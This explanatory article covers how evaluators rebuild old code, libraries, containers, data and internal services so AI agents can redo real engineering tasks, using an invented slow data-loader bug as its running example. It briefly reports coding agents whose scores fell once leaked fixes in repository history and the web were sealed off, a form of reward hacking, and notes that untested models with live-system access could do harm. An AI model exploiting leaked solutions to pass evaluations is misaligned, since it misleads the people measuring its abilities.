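# Restoring past software environments so that AI agents can redo real engineering tasks

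## What it takes to rerun a finished engineering task

Rerunning a finished engineering task means giving an AI agent a job that a human engineer has already done, in conditions close to the engineer's own, and checking the agent's work. An AI agent here is a language model that works through many steps by itself, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the output. A program called the harness gives the model the tools to do this and runs it on the task. The job, called a historical work item, may be a bug fix, a new feature or the diagnosis of a training run that went wrong.

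Companies rerun finished tasks to learn whether a model could do the work of their own staff. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a coding model, OpenAI says a key goal is to measure if and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. Finished tasks suit this purpose because they come from real work and are known to be solvable.

Other ways of evaluating an agent are slower or less informative. According to *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), a live comparison between two agents at Meta needs weeks to give a statistically clear answer, and public benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) differ from Meta's work in programming language, style of request and code structure. Public tasks also leak into training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that every leading model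 OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks in that widely used benchmark. A company's private code history should be mostly free of this problem, unless the company trains its models on its own code.

Rerunning a finished engineering task is hard mainly because engineers rely on a lot besides the code, and much of it changes or disappears within months. Most of the published evidence on restoring it comes from ordinary software engineering, and there is less from frontier AI research.

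### One work item and what it rested on

In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company is training a language model on a few hundred graphics processors (GPUs). After some hours, the run slows by a third. The researcher traces the slowdown to the data loader, the part of the program that reads training text from storage and feeds it to the GPUs. Whenever the loader moves to a new part of the dataset, it rereads the whole of a long index file. For months this did no harm, because the company's storage package kept a copy of the index in memory. A colleague remembers that a recent version of the package stopped doing so. The researcher changes twelve lines so that the loader keeps its own copy of the index, and the run recovers. A few months later, the team behind the storage package restores the in-memory copy.

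Bugs like this matter to AI developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes debugging as a skill that could dramatically speed up research, since bugs waste computing power and delay the testing of ideas.

A real case closely resembled the invented one. *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, started a month-long training run on 384 GPUs and saw its speed drop sharply within hours. The team suspected hardware, and monitoring showed that the shared storage was running out of room and repeatedly evicting pieces of the 24-terabyte dataset. The engineers moved the data to local disks, but the drops in speed continued. They then reproduced the drops on any single machine they chose, which ruled out the hardware. The only remaining possibility was the planned length of the run. When they shortened it from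 about 3 million steps to 32,000, the drops shrank, and they found that the data loader was building an index that grew with the number of steps. None of the shorter trial runs had shown the problem.

Some vocabulary helps in describing what such a fix depends on. Programmers keep code in a repository, which holds every saved version, and each saved version is a commit. To change the shared code, an engineer usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of edits that colleagues review and then merge. In the invented case, the merged twelve lines are the reference change, and the recorded state of the code just before them is the base commit. The researcher used these things:

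| What the researcher used | Its part in the fix |
|---|---|
| Base commit | The code with the slow loader in it |
| Uncommitted local edits | Timing messages that the researcher added on one machine and never saved to the repository |
| Libraries | Public packages without which the training program does not start |
| Compiler | The tool that turns the loader's fastest parts into machine code |
| Internal package | The company's storage code, whose new version exposed the bug |
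| Code search | A service that finds every place where the company's code calls the loader |
| Dataset | Enough text for the loader to move to a new part often |
| Job scheduler | The system that assigns GPUs and starts the run |
| Dashboards | Charts on which the GPUs were visibly waiting for data |
| Colleagues | The memory that the storage package had changed |

Only the base commit is sure to be in the repository. The libraries, compiler and internal package are dependencies, meaning outside software that the code needs to build or run. Together with the code, tools, data, services and hardware, they form the environment, which is everything besides the task statement that affects how the work runs.

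A project's dependencies can become unavailable even when nobody changes its code. Nourry and Higo (2026) list the usual causes in *RELAY*: publishers retire the base systems that builds start from, package archives delete old versions, installers move, and download addresses stop working. They call the resulting failures environment decay.

The common defence is a snapshot, a stored copy of part of an environment at one moment. For software, this is usually a container, which packages a program with its dependencies so that it behaves much the same on any machine. Making one can be quick for popular public code. For *FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on 24 widely used Python packages, writing down the installation commands took about three minutes per repository. Scripts then packed each repository into an image for Docker, a standard container system. A container can preserve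 the invented researcher's libraries and compiler, but not access to a GPU cluster or a colleague.

Many large companies keep most of their projects and shared tools in a monorepo, one very large repository. A single commit fixes the version of a huge amount of code, but the services around that code keep changing. Jha and colleagues explain that code search at Meta, for example, follows the latest version of the code and cannot go back to match an old one.

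### From old code to a graded attempt

The basic procedure has five steps, and OpenAI's internal tests on its own past code changes follow the same outline.

1. Check out the base commit, so that the agent sees the code as it stood just before the fix.
2. Restore the environment. Where a live service is gone, put a stand-in service in its place: a recording, an imitation or a smaller copy.
3. Hide the reference change.
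4. Give the agent a written description of the task and let it work.
5. Run tests on the result.

SWE-bench, the public benchmark that made this pattern standard, gives the model roughly what the software's maintainer would have had. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, this consists of the code before the fix and the text of the reported issue.

Deleting the fix from the code may not hide it from the agent, because the repository may still contain later commits and the merged pull request may be on the public web. Leakage is information like this, which gives away the solution and was not available to the original engineer. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that some coding agents' scores fell sharply after testers at the coding-tool company Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access.

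Grading rests mainly on fail-to-pass tests, which fail without the reference change and pass with it. For the slow loader, a suitable test would run through several parts of a small dataset and count how many times the loader reads the index file from storage, which should be many times before the fix and once after it. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the change, catch an agent that fixes the loader but breaks something else. The model normally sees neither kind of test. The tests themselves need to be checked before any agent starts. *FeatureBench* removes a feature from working code, confirms that the fail-to-pass tests now fail, then restores the feature and confirms that all the tests pass.

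A good solution can fail its tests. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, so some apparent model errors came from a badly restored environment. Research tasks are also difficult to grade because they often produce a diagnosis instead of a code change. A unit test can't check a diagnosis such as "the storage package dropped its copy of the index", so a grader has to compare the agent's explanation with the cause that the researcher found.

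### Building, behaving and being as hard as before

When people say that an old task "works again", they may mean that the code builds, that the software behaves as it did before, or that the task is as hard as it was originally. A restored task can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Many attempts to restore old software fail at the build, the step that turns source code into a program that runs. Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and Gortázar (2024), in *Testing the past*, tried to run the tests of old versions of Java projects and found that the build was the main obstacle. They measure testability, the extent to which an old version's tests still run and succeed, separately from whether the version builds. Fixing one error is weak evidence that the restoration is nearly done, because the fix may expose another. Nourry and Higo point out that repairing a container image may reveal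 a missing dependency, and supplying that dependency may then reveal an incompatible compiler.

A program that builds successfully can still behave differently from the original. Nourry and Higo restore old versions of open-source programs in which automated testing found a crash or other fault. They count a restoration as complete only if the recorded input that caused the fault still triggers it. To keep the comparison valid, their system may change build scripts, package settings and download addresses, but it rejects edits to the program's source or the recorded input.

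The invented work item shows how a restored environment can build without reproducing the original problem. Suppose the old storage package is no longer on the company's servers and a tester installs today's version. The training program builds and runs at full speed, because today's package again keeps the index in memory. The faulty loader is unchanged, but it causes no symptom for anyone to investigate. The test that counts reads now passes on the unfixed code, so it is no longer a fail-to-pass test. A careful tester would notice this, but one who checked only the build would miss it.

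Difficulty is the hardest of the three aims to verify because no test checks it. Even if the slowdown is back and the tests work properly, the task can be easier or harder than the original. If the task description mentions that the loader rereads its index, the agent can skip the diagnosis, which was most of the job. The task is harder if the agent lacks the dashboards that showed the GPUs were waiting for data. The agent also has nobody to ask who remembers the change in the storage package.

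The Hugging Face case shows that simplifying the environment can make a task easier or harder. The drops appeared on a single machine, so a tester could reproduce the bug without 384 GPUs. But the task would be easier, because an agent that started on one machine with local disks would never have to rule out the shared storage or a faulty node, which the team suspected first. If the tester also shortened the planned run to save money, the drops would shrink, and the agent might have too little evidence to diagnose the bug.

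Fidelity is how closely a restored environment behaves like the original for the task in question. What must be restored therefore depends on the task. Correcting a misspelt error message needs almost nothing beyond the base commit, whereas fixing the slow loader needs the right storage package and enough data to exercise the loader.

### Three strategies

**Restoring the past**, the most literal approach, means rebuilding the old environment around the old code. *OdinEval* (2026), a benchmark for repairing programs in the Odin programming language, pins the compiler release, the operating system, the environment variables, and each test's time limit and exit code. If the exact old tools cannot be reconstructed, it leaves the task out rather than substituting a modern compiler. This rule keeps the reruns faithful to the originals but reduces the number of tasks, and those that remain may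 well be the ones with the simplest environments. The same rule would exclude the slow loader once the old storage package became unobtainable.

**Backing out** the change means removing the reference change from today's code, which already builds, so that the task can be done again there. This avoids most of the decay problem because dependencies and services are current and working. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose this method for *Change2Task*, a Microsoft Research project, because they consider rebuilding an old environment for every task "costly and brittle". Meta also backs out changes, since it cannot rewind its monorepo. Qi and colleagues keep a task only if its target tests pass on the modern code before the change is removed, fail afterwards, and pass again after a repair.

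The drawback of backing out a fix is that the rest of the code has changed since. Later edits may overlap with the old fix so that nobody can remove it cleanly, and newer documents may describe the bug. Backing out fails for the slow loader. The tester can delete the twelve lines from today's loader, but today's storage package hides the effect, so the target test still passes and the check that Qi and colleagues use would reject the task.

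**Keeping only records** avoids running the old system. The tester saves the code, logs, charts and output files, and asks the agent to work out what went wrong. OpenAI built a set of such questions from internal problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Records do not decay the way a build does, and they need no cluster. They can also preserve things that a container would not, such as how a dashboard looked at the time.

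An agent with only the logs cannot experiment. The invented researcher found the fault by adding timing messages and running the program again, but this agent must rely on what somebody already recorded. If nobody recorded the number needed to identify the fault, the agent may have no way to find the answer. OpenAI later reported that some problems in its own set could not be solved under test conditions, which made the overall results harder to interpret.

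Testers can combine these approaches within one task. For the slow loader, a workable version might include the old code and the old storage package in a container, a small storage server that is slow on purpose, and a saved copy of the dashboard from the afternoon the run slowed down.

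## Engineering analysis: which code, libraries and tools can be frozen

Putting the slow loader back together means deciding which parts of the old environment to copy exactly and which to leave as they are today. It helps to write the result of a run as a function of everything that can affect it:

result = f(code, dependencies, toolchain, data, services, hardware, clock, chance)

A tester can freeze the code, dependencies and toolchain (the compilers, interpreters and build tools) almost perfectly if somebody saved the right things at the time. Data and live services more often need a stand-in. Files mostly can't capture the hardware, the clock (the date and time that a program reads from the machine) or chance (random numbers and the order in which parallel operations finish).

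### Source code

Code can be frozen more reliably than any other part of the environment. Git, the most common system for keeping code history, identifies each commit by a hash, a short string computed from the commit's contents. Changing one byte in one file produces a different hash, so a tester who checks out the base commit by its hash gets exactly the files in that commit, or an error.

Restoring a commit does not recover uncommitted work, such as the researcher's timing messages in the slow loader, or anything that the repository only points to. A submodule is a second repository nested inside the first, and the outer repository stores only its address and a commit hash. If someone deletes the inner repository, the hash still identifies the right version, but the files are gone. Large files are often handled similarly with Git LFS, an extension that puts a small pointer in the repository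 and keeps the real file on a server. If a checkout cannot reach that server, a program that needs a gigabyte of model weights gets the three-line pointer file instead. Fetching the submodules and large files when making the snapshot easily prevents both problems, which are hard to fix afterwards.

The tester also has to decide how much Git history the agent may see. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark about how repositories change over time, has two types of task. In one, the agent gets only the files from before the fix, without any history. This stops later commits from leaking the solution, but it also removes information the original engineer had, which might include who last changed the slow loader's index code and why. In the other type, the agent gets the history up to a cutoff, which seems better for rerunning a debugging job. The tester then has to delete later branches and tags too,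 since the fix may be in one of them.

### Lock files and past dates

Most projects specify a range of acceptable versions for each library and let an installer choose among them. According to its documentation, uv, a Python installer from Astral, picks the newest allowed version by default. In the documentation's example, a request for version 2.0.0 or later of Flask, a web library, installs Flask 3.0.0 and six other packages that Flask needs. The same request may install different versions of these seven packages next month.

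In *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) took Python projects whose tests passed with libraries from the commit's date, then reran the tests on the same code with libraries from July 2025. At least one test failed in 36.8% of the projects, though some of these failures were timeouts or faults inside the libraries. In one project from April 2023, the data library pandas went from version 1.3.5 to 2.3.1, which no longer had a function that the code called.

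A lock file prevents this drift. It lists the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and usually a hash of each file to download. The hashes matter because a version number does not always identify a single file. Until July 2026, maintainers could add new files to old releases on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, so two installations of the same version could receive different files. As a security measure, PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

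Many projects never committed a lock file, and a typical Python lock file does not pin the compiler or the operating system's libraries. The right version of Python may also be uncertain. Fujii and colleagues had a language model read each project's configuration files to find the version, with a fallback for projects that did not specify one.

Without a lock file, a tester can resolve the dependencies as of a past date:

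1. Choose a date, normally the day the engineer did the work.
2. Hide every package file that someone uploaded after it.
3. Let the ordinary installer choose from what remains.

Both main Python installers now support this. uv has an option for it, and PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) lists a similar one among the new features in version 26.0 of pip, the standard installer. Fujii and colleagues got the same effect with a proxy, a program between the installer and PyPI that filters what the installer receives. *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (2023) describes such a proxy for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages.

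The dates in the issue tracker are often a better guide than commit dates when choosing a cutoff for library versions. Willison, in *uv pip install --exclude-newer example*, points to a project whose automated tests use the date of the latest commit. That is convenient, but if nobody had changed the repository for two months before a fix, the base commit's date would exclude two months of library releases that the engineer could have installed.

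A date cutoff also works only if the package index publishes upload times, and private package servers may not. Choy (2026) reports in *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* that Artifactory, a commercial package server, provides them to installers only after an administrator turns on a particular feature. When upload times are missing, uv treats the files as unavailable unless the tester exempts the index from the cutoff. The exemption lets the installation work, but it also allows the newest version of every package on that index. For the slow loader, that would include today's storage package, which hides the bug. Astral also notes that the cutoff ignores dependencies that come directly from a Git repository.

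The upload-time problem also affected uv's own tests. As uv's *Use a mirror with upload timestamps for PyTorch* explains, many tests in old versions of uv had started to fail because the separate index for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, kept changing. The developers fixed this by mirroring that index and adding upload times. But the mirror recorded when each file was copied instead of when it was originally uploaded, so some tests needed a later cutoff, which let in newer packages from PyPI. A mirror made for this purpose should keep the original upload times.

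### Archives, private packages and vendored copies

Deleted packages can be restored only if someone archived them, because hiding new files does not bring back old ones. Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, keeps a public archive of its past packages, browsable by date. A company can do much the same by keeping every package that a past build used, which takes storage but very little work.

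Saving a copy matters most for internal packages because nobody outside the company has one. If the old storage package is missing from the company's server, the tester may still be able to rebuild it from the package's repository. But the tester would first have to restore the libraries and compiler needed to build it, and only then could the original restoration start.

A team can avoid the problem by vendoring a library, which means copying its source into the project's own repository. The base commit then includes the library, and the commit hash covers it. If the training team had vendored the storage package, the base commit would have included the version that exposed the bug. Few teams vendor everything, because it makes the repository larger and somebody has to update the copies by hand.

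### One library, four versions

Suppose a project accepts any version of a library from 1.4 up. On the day of the task, the engineer had version 1.7, although the newest was 1.9. Today the newest is 2.3. Such gaps are common because installers usually don't upgrade a library that already satisfies the stated range, so an engineer who installed 1.7 when it was new could easily have kept it.

| Method | Version the tester gets |
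|---|---|
| Ordinary installation today | 2.3 |
| Installing the lowest allowed version | 1.4 |
| Date cutoff on the day of the task | 1.9 |
| Lock file in the base commit | The listed version, which is 1.7 if the engineer installed from the file |
| Rebuilding a container today from a recipe that repeats the range | 2.3 |
| Stored container that a test server built from scratch on the day of the task | 1.9 |
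| Package list or disk image from the engineer's machine | 1.7 |
| Vendored copy in the base commit | The version that the team copied |

The date cutoff reproduces a fresh installation from that day, which may differ from what the engineer was using. The difference is often harmless, but suppose the engineer had version 1.7 of a library and the cutoff installs 1.9. If the task was to work around a bug in 1.7 that 1.8 fixed, the fail-to-pass test will pass before the agent changes any code. If the task instead came from customers whose fresh installations of 1.9 had a problem, the engineer's 1.7 may not reproduce it.

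If the installed version wasn't recorded, a tester can try each of the six candidates from 1.4 to 1.9 (assuming no smaller releases in between). The tester runs the fail-to-pass test on each version, with and without the reference change, and keeps the versions where the test fails without the change and passes with it. This doesn't show which of those versions the engineer had, and an agent may see different error messages on each.

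### Container images

A container image stores installed files, so nobody has to choose software versions again. People often confuse the image with its Dockerfile, which lists the commands that build it. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reviewed 56 publications and found that some treat the two as interchangeable and claim that either will produce the same environment.

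The same researchers then tried to rebuild 5,298 images from recipes that had worked in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built. For 1,096 of these, the researchers could list the packages in both the original image and the new one, and only 70 pairs had the same packages at the same versions. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages differed. An old recipe that runs without errors is therefore poor evidence that it has restored the old environment.

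Part of the reason is that recipes usually start from a base image identified by a tag, a label such as "python:3.11-slim" that the publisher moves to a new image with each update. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image. Using a digest fixes the base image but not what the recipe installs afterwards. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) gives a short example that uses a digest, fixes the timestamps and requires exactly Flask 3.0.0. Two builds of it come out identical, but the recipe does not fix the versions of the packages that Flask needs, so a build next year could well differ.

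A digest also doesn't keep the image available. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that the original builds had uploaded to public or private registries, and 2,079 were no longer accessible. The safe practice is to save the image itself in storage that the tester controls.

Saving the recipe is still worthwhile, because a finished image is awkward to inspect or change and may depend on steps that nobody wrote down. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up projects and repeats the whole setup in a clean container before accepting it, since cached packages or manually set variables can make a broken setup look finished. In the paper's main example, an agent installed Node 17, which runs JavaScript programs, without any error. That version lacks an old hashing method that the project's web interface needed, but the failure appeared only seven steps later.

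For a rerun, though, the tester may want to keep leftover state, because the caches and forgotten settings on the engineer's machine were sometimes involved in the bug. An image of that machine preserves this state, which a clean recipe would lose.

### Builds that declare every input

A hermetic build can use only its declared inputs. The package manager Nix works this way. It treats a package as a function of its source code, dependencies and build instructions, and builds it in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else on the machine. The result goes into a folder whose name includes a hash of all the inputs, so changing the compiler produces a new folder and leaves the old package untouched. A tester who pins one commit of the Nix package collection pins the version of everything in it, including the compiler and system libraries. In the worked example, Nix would install whichever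 version of the library the collection contained at that commit.

Bazel, a build tool from Google, applies a similar idea to a company's own code. Each build step lists its input files and tools, and Bazel can run the step in a sandbox where only those are visible. But by default, Bazel uses the C++ compiler it finds on the machine, so a team that wants to freeze the compiler has to declare a fixed one.

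The best evidence on hermetic builds comes from Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* They carried out 709,816 package builds from 17 versions of the Nix collection, dated 2017 to 2023. In every version, more than 99% of the builds succeeded. Between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, except for a dip in June 2020. An update to pip had changed how it compiled Python files, so the share of Python packages with identical results fell to 6%, though they still built.

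Some of the remaining differences came from inputs that the sandbox did not hide. The researchers found build dates in about 15% of the packages that differed. Smaller numbers contained the kernel version or environment variables, including the machine's number of processor cores.

The 99% figure applies to old builds whose inputs are all still available. Malka and colleagues took each package's source code and dependencies from the public Nix cache, which stores earlier downloads and builds, and did not test whether these inputs would be available without it. A company that relies on Nix to rebuild old software should keep its own copy of them.

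Debian gets similar results with a more conventional system. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that 95.6% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in the current release, and 97.2% in the next one, are bit-for-bit identical when volunteers rebuild them. Each rebuild starts from a file describing the build environment, which Debian saved during the original build and which testers of old tasks rarely have. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that cannot be reproduced will no longer enter the next release, although the team can grant exceptions.

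Ordinary projects fall far short of this. Solarin built 1,123 container images twice in a row with the same tools, and only 2.7% of the pairs were identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 18.6% identical. Many of the other images differed in their system logs or caches.

Most of these differences do not matter for rerunning a task. For example, a different time in an installation log does not affect the slow loader. Bit-for-bit identity is strong proof that two pieces of software are the same, but its absence proves very little. Having the same packages at the same versions is a more useful standard, though the Docker results show that even this is rare unless somebody planned for it. The figures are also weak evidence about old training code, because they come from general software, much of which never uses a GPU.

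### What a container leaves out

A container uses its host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Linux developers try hard to keep old programs working on new kernels, so most tasks are unaffected. Tasks about disk speed or memory use are more likely to be affected, because a new kernel may schedule the same work differently. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, can include its own kernel.

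A container also uses the host machine's GPU driver, even though a machine learning image usually includes CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its GPUs. Nvidia designs new drivers to run programs from older versions of CUDA, so a newer driver usually works. A recent image often fails on a machine with an old driver, and may not start at all.

Certificates and credentials saved in an image may no longer work when the image is restored. A certificate proves a server's identity for a limited period, so an old image may hold expired certificates or lack the newer ones it needs to trust today's servers. Passwords and access tokens also expire, and a careful company cancels them when staff leave. Storing working credentials in an image would be a security mistake, so the tester has to issue new ones with limited access.

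A container also reads the current date from its host. Suppose an old test creates a subscription that ends on a fixed day in 2025 and checks that it is active. The test passed when the engineer ran it but fails now, although the code and libraries are the same. Some tools can give the program an earlier date, but it may then reject today's servers because their certificates are not valid yet. Changing the date is therefore safest in an environment with no network access.

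### GPU results and retired chips

Even on the same GPU, two runs of the same program can give different numbers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and in some operations the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

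Setting a random seed, the starting number for a program's random choices, does not control that order. PyTorch has a setting that makes it use fixed-order operations where it can, which usually slows it down. Results may still change with a different GPU model or a new version of the math libraries, which use different methods on different chips. During training, small rounding differences affect every later step, so a repeated run rarely produces exactly the same model.

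A grader therefore should not require exact numbers from a training task. One solution is to run the reference change several times to measure how much the results vary. If five runs end with an error measure between 2.31 and 2.34, an agent's result of 2.33 is no evidence of a mistake. A test that avoids the noise is better still. For example, the grader can count how often the slow loader reads its index file instead of timing the run, because the count is the same on any GPU.

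Data centres eventually retire old GPUs, and this can force changes in the software. GPU code is compiled for particular generations of chip, so an old version of PyTorch may not run on a newer GPU. The tester then has to install a newer PyTorch, which may need a newer Python and newer versions of other libraries. A snapshot of the dependencies can therefore become unusable even though every file in it is intact.

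New hardware can also remove the problem that the engineer solved. A program that ran out of memory on a GPU with 40 gigabytes may run without trouble on one with 80. The tester can imitate the old limit by capping the program's memory, but speed is harder to imitate. With the slow loader, faster GPUs would spend even more of their time waiting for data, and on much slower ones the fault might go unnoticed.

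### The odds that every part survives

A simple model shows why one missing part so often makes a restoration fail. Suppose a task needs 12 external parts, such as packages, base images and download sites, and each has a 0.95 probability of surviving a year. If they survive or fail independently, the probability that all 12 survive is about 0.54 (0.95^12) after one year and, at the same yearly rate, about 0.29 (0.95^24) after two.

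In the model, if the tester safely stores copies of nine of the 12 parts, only three can still disappear, and the probability for one year rises to about 0.86.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 12 parts come from one server and fail only when it does, the probability that they all survive is 0.95. In the worst case, the failures never overlap, and the probability is 1 − 12 × 0.05, or 0.40. The true probability is between 0.40 and 0.95, however the failures are related.

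Shared causes make it harder to predict how many tasks in a collection will survive. If 100 tasks each depend on their own 12 parts, about 54 should survive the year, and usually between 45 and 65 will. If all 100 depend on the same 12 parts, either all survive or none do. In real collections, many failures seem to share causes. Nourry and Higo sorted 4,513 failed builds of old open-source software by their error messages, and groups of at least five similar failures accounted for 71% of them. Similar messages can have different causes, but where the cause is the same, one repair may restore many tasks.

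## Engineering analysis: data, internal services and computing clusters

Storing a copy preserves a package or a container image because each is a fixed set of files, but a live service keeps changing while people use it. The hypothetical researcher used at least four such services to fix the slow loader: the shared storage, the code search, the job scheduler and the dashboards. A tester can't return any of them to the afternoon when the run slowed down by checking out a commit.

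A service's response depends on the request and on the service's state, which is everything it has stored so far. The request may also change that state:

(response, new state) = g(request, current state)

Git can preserve g, the service's own program, but not the service's state, which sits in databases and memory and is constantly changed by other people. If the researcher's job waited 40 minutes for GPUs, other teams' jobs caused the wait, and the researcher's repository has no record of those jobs.

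Safety is a separate obstacle because an internal service may hold private data, and a request to it can have real effects, such as starting hundreds of GPUs or deleting a dataset. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that rebuilding the exact outside state may be infeasible in practice, but an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that testers are trying to predict.

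A tester can keep a versioned copy of the data, replay recorded responses, write an imitation of the service, run a smaller replica, allow limited access to the real service, or have a language model make up the responses.

### A versioned copy of the data

Versioned storage works much like Git. The system never overwrites a file, and it records each version of a dataset as a list of files with their hashes, so a tester who knows a version's identifier can retrieve that version. Some databases log every change, so an administrator can restore a backup and then apply the logged changes up to a chosen minute.

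Versions of a dataset share their unchanged files, so they need less storage than full copies. If 1% of a 24-terabyte dataset changed each day, 30 daily versions would add about 7 terabytes to the original, whereas 30 full copies would take 720 terabytes. Companies still often delete old versions to save money. Training scripts also often load the latest version without recording which one it was.

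Some deletions are meant to be permanent, such as when a person has their data erased under a privacy law or a licence to use some text runs out. The company may then have to delete the records from old snapshots too.

Deleting a single document can change a task completely. If a malformed document crashed the loader and the company later deleted that document, the crash can't be reproduced. Deleting an unrelated document can also matter, because most training programs shuffle their data. Even with the same random seed, 1,000,000 documents and 999,999 can end up in very different orders, so the batch that caused trouble at step 41,000 may no longer exist. A tester can often avoid this by replacing each deleted document with meaningless text of the same length. That would work for the slow loader, which rereads its index regardless of what the documents contain.

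Checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, are harder to keep because of their size. To continue a run exactly, the tester needs the model's weights, the optimiser's running averages (which determine the size of each update), the loader's position in the data and the state of the random number generators. In a common setup, the weights and running averages take 14 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 980 gigabytes for a full checkpoint, or 140 gigabytes for a compact copy of the weights alone. Teams therefore delete most of their checkpoints. If a run failed at step 41,000 and the last full checkpoint is from step 40,000, the tester has to repeat 1,000 steps of training, and the failure may not recur because GPU rounding can differ between runs.

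An experiment tracker, which stores the settings and charts of every training run, is easier to restore. Its entries usually have timestamps, so the tester can export everything up to the date of the task. This leaves out the researcher's next run, which contains the fix, is probably in the same project, and might have a name that gives the fix away, like "cached-index". Comments and labels need to be checked separately, since someone may have edited them after the fix without changing the date of the run.

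### Recorded requests and responses

A recording stores each request to a service together with the response. During the test, a program between the agent and the network looks up the agent's request and returns the stored response. The benchmark *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has a record mode, which fetches and stores any response it doesn't have yet, and a replay mode, which uses only stored responses and returns an error if there is none for the request.

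Recordings take few resources to replay, and the tester can remove private data from them beforehand. But somebody has to make the recording while the engineer works, and it has to cover every service involved. *NovaFabric* (2026), a September paper on a recorder for agent runs, reports that only two of ten replays ran to completion. The replays used recorded responses for the AI model but not for the tools, so tool calls still went to the live environment. In one check, the replayed program tried to reach a real remote machine and timed out. By October the recorder could also replay some tool results, and *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a replay that stops by default at any call without a recorded response.

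A recording covers only what the engineer did, and an agent may reasonably do something else. Suppose the log for the slow loader holds one submission to the job scheduler: 64 GPUs, 4 loader processes per machine and 2,000 steps. The recorded output shows the GPUs waiting for data 30% of the time. An agent with the same problem might try 16 loader processes to see if the waiting shrinks. Nobody ever ran that configuration, so the tester has to choose what the agent gets:

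- **An error.** The agent may conclude that the scheduler is broken or does not allow 16 processes.
- **The recorded result for 4 processes.** The agent will think that the number of processes makes no difference, which may be false.
- **An invented result.** The agent may follow a false clue.
- **A real run.** This gives a true answer but needs a working cluster.

Recording more runs helps only a little. Five settings with four sensible values each give 1,024 configurations (4^5), and six recorded runs would cover 0.6% of them.

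A replay can fail even when the agent's request is in the recording. If it returns responses in their original order, it fails when the agent makes two requests in the opposite order. *Beyond Task Success* avoids this problem by looking up each response by its request. But the same request can have different responses. For example, an engineer who asks for a job's status three times may get "queued", "running" and "finished", so the replay still has to keep track of which status comes next.

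Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured how far recordings go. They had a language model explore 993 public tools, recorded every call, and built tasks from the results. Agents then attempted some of these tasks with a simulator in place of the real tools. If a call was not in the recordings, a second language model decided how to answer it. The agents made 124,765 calls:

| What the agent received | Share of calls |
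|---|---|
| The recorded response to an identical call | 33.1% |
| The recorded response to a call that the second model judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| A new response that the second model based on similar recordings | 13.8% |
| An error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues argue that most of the errors were responses to mistaken calls. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls differed greatly from anything recorded, compared with 13.8% in successful ones. This is reasonable evidence, but some attempts may have failed because a sensible call returned an error, and the comparison can't show how many.

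Internal services would probably do worse. The researchers excluded every tool that required a login or kept state between calls, and a company's job scheduler does both. Their tasks were also short, with reference solutions averaging three calls. Building the collection cost about $47,000, or $9 per finished task.

### A hand-written imitation

An imitation is a small program that follows the service's rules. For example, an imitated scheduler can accept any configuration, check it against the limits, issue a job number and move the job from "queued" to "running" to "finished". Unlike a recording, an imitation can respond to requests that nobody has sent before. Writing one takes an engineer's time, but it can be reused for many tasks.

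When an imitation of a service fails, it is usually because it lacks some behaviour its author didn't think of. For example, a message queue holds jobs or messages until another program takes them, and many real queues occasionally deliver the same message twice. A simple imitation delivers everything exactly once and in order, so it can't reproduce a bug in which a program charged a customer twice after a repeated message.

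An imitated scheduler also can't determine how fast a job would run. For the slow loader, it could report that the agent's job with 16 loader processes had finished, but the scheduler's author would have had to guess how long the GPUs waited.

Checking an imitation against the real service requires starting both from the same state. Otherwise, the imitation may fail only because it lacks a user account that the real service has. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark that imitates personal apps in code, works out the starting state from each record of real use and loads it into the imitation before the comparison. Its imitations reproduced the real tools' error codes and response formats, whereas a simpler method returned generic error messages. These details matter for debugging because engineers often use the exact wording of an error to find the cause of a fault.

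### A smaller working replica

A replica runs the service's real software on fewer machines and with less data. For the slow loader, it could consist of the old storage software on one server, a few parts of the dataset, and the real scheduler managing two GPU machines. The agent can then try 16 loader processes and get a real measurement. The tester has to pay for the machines and get the old service running.

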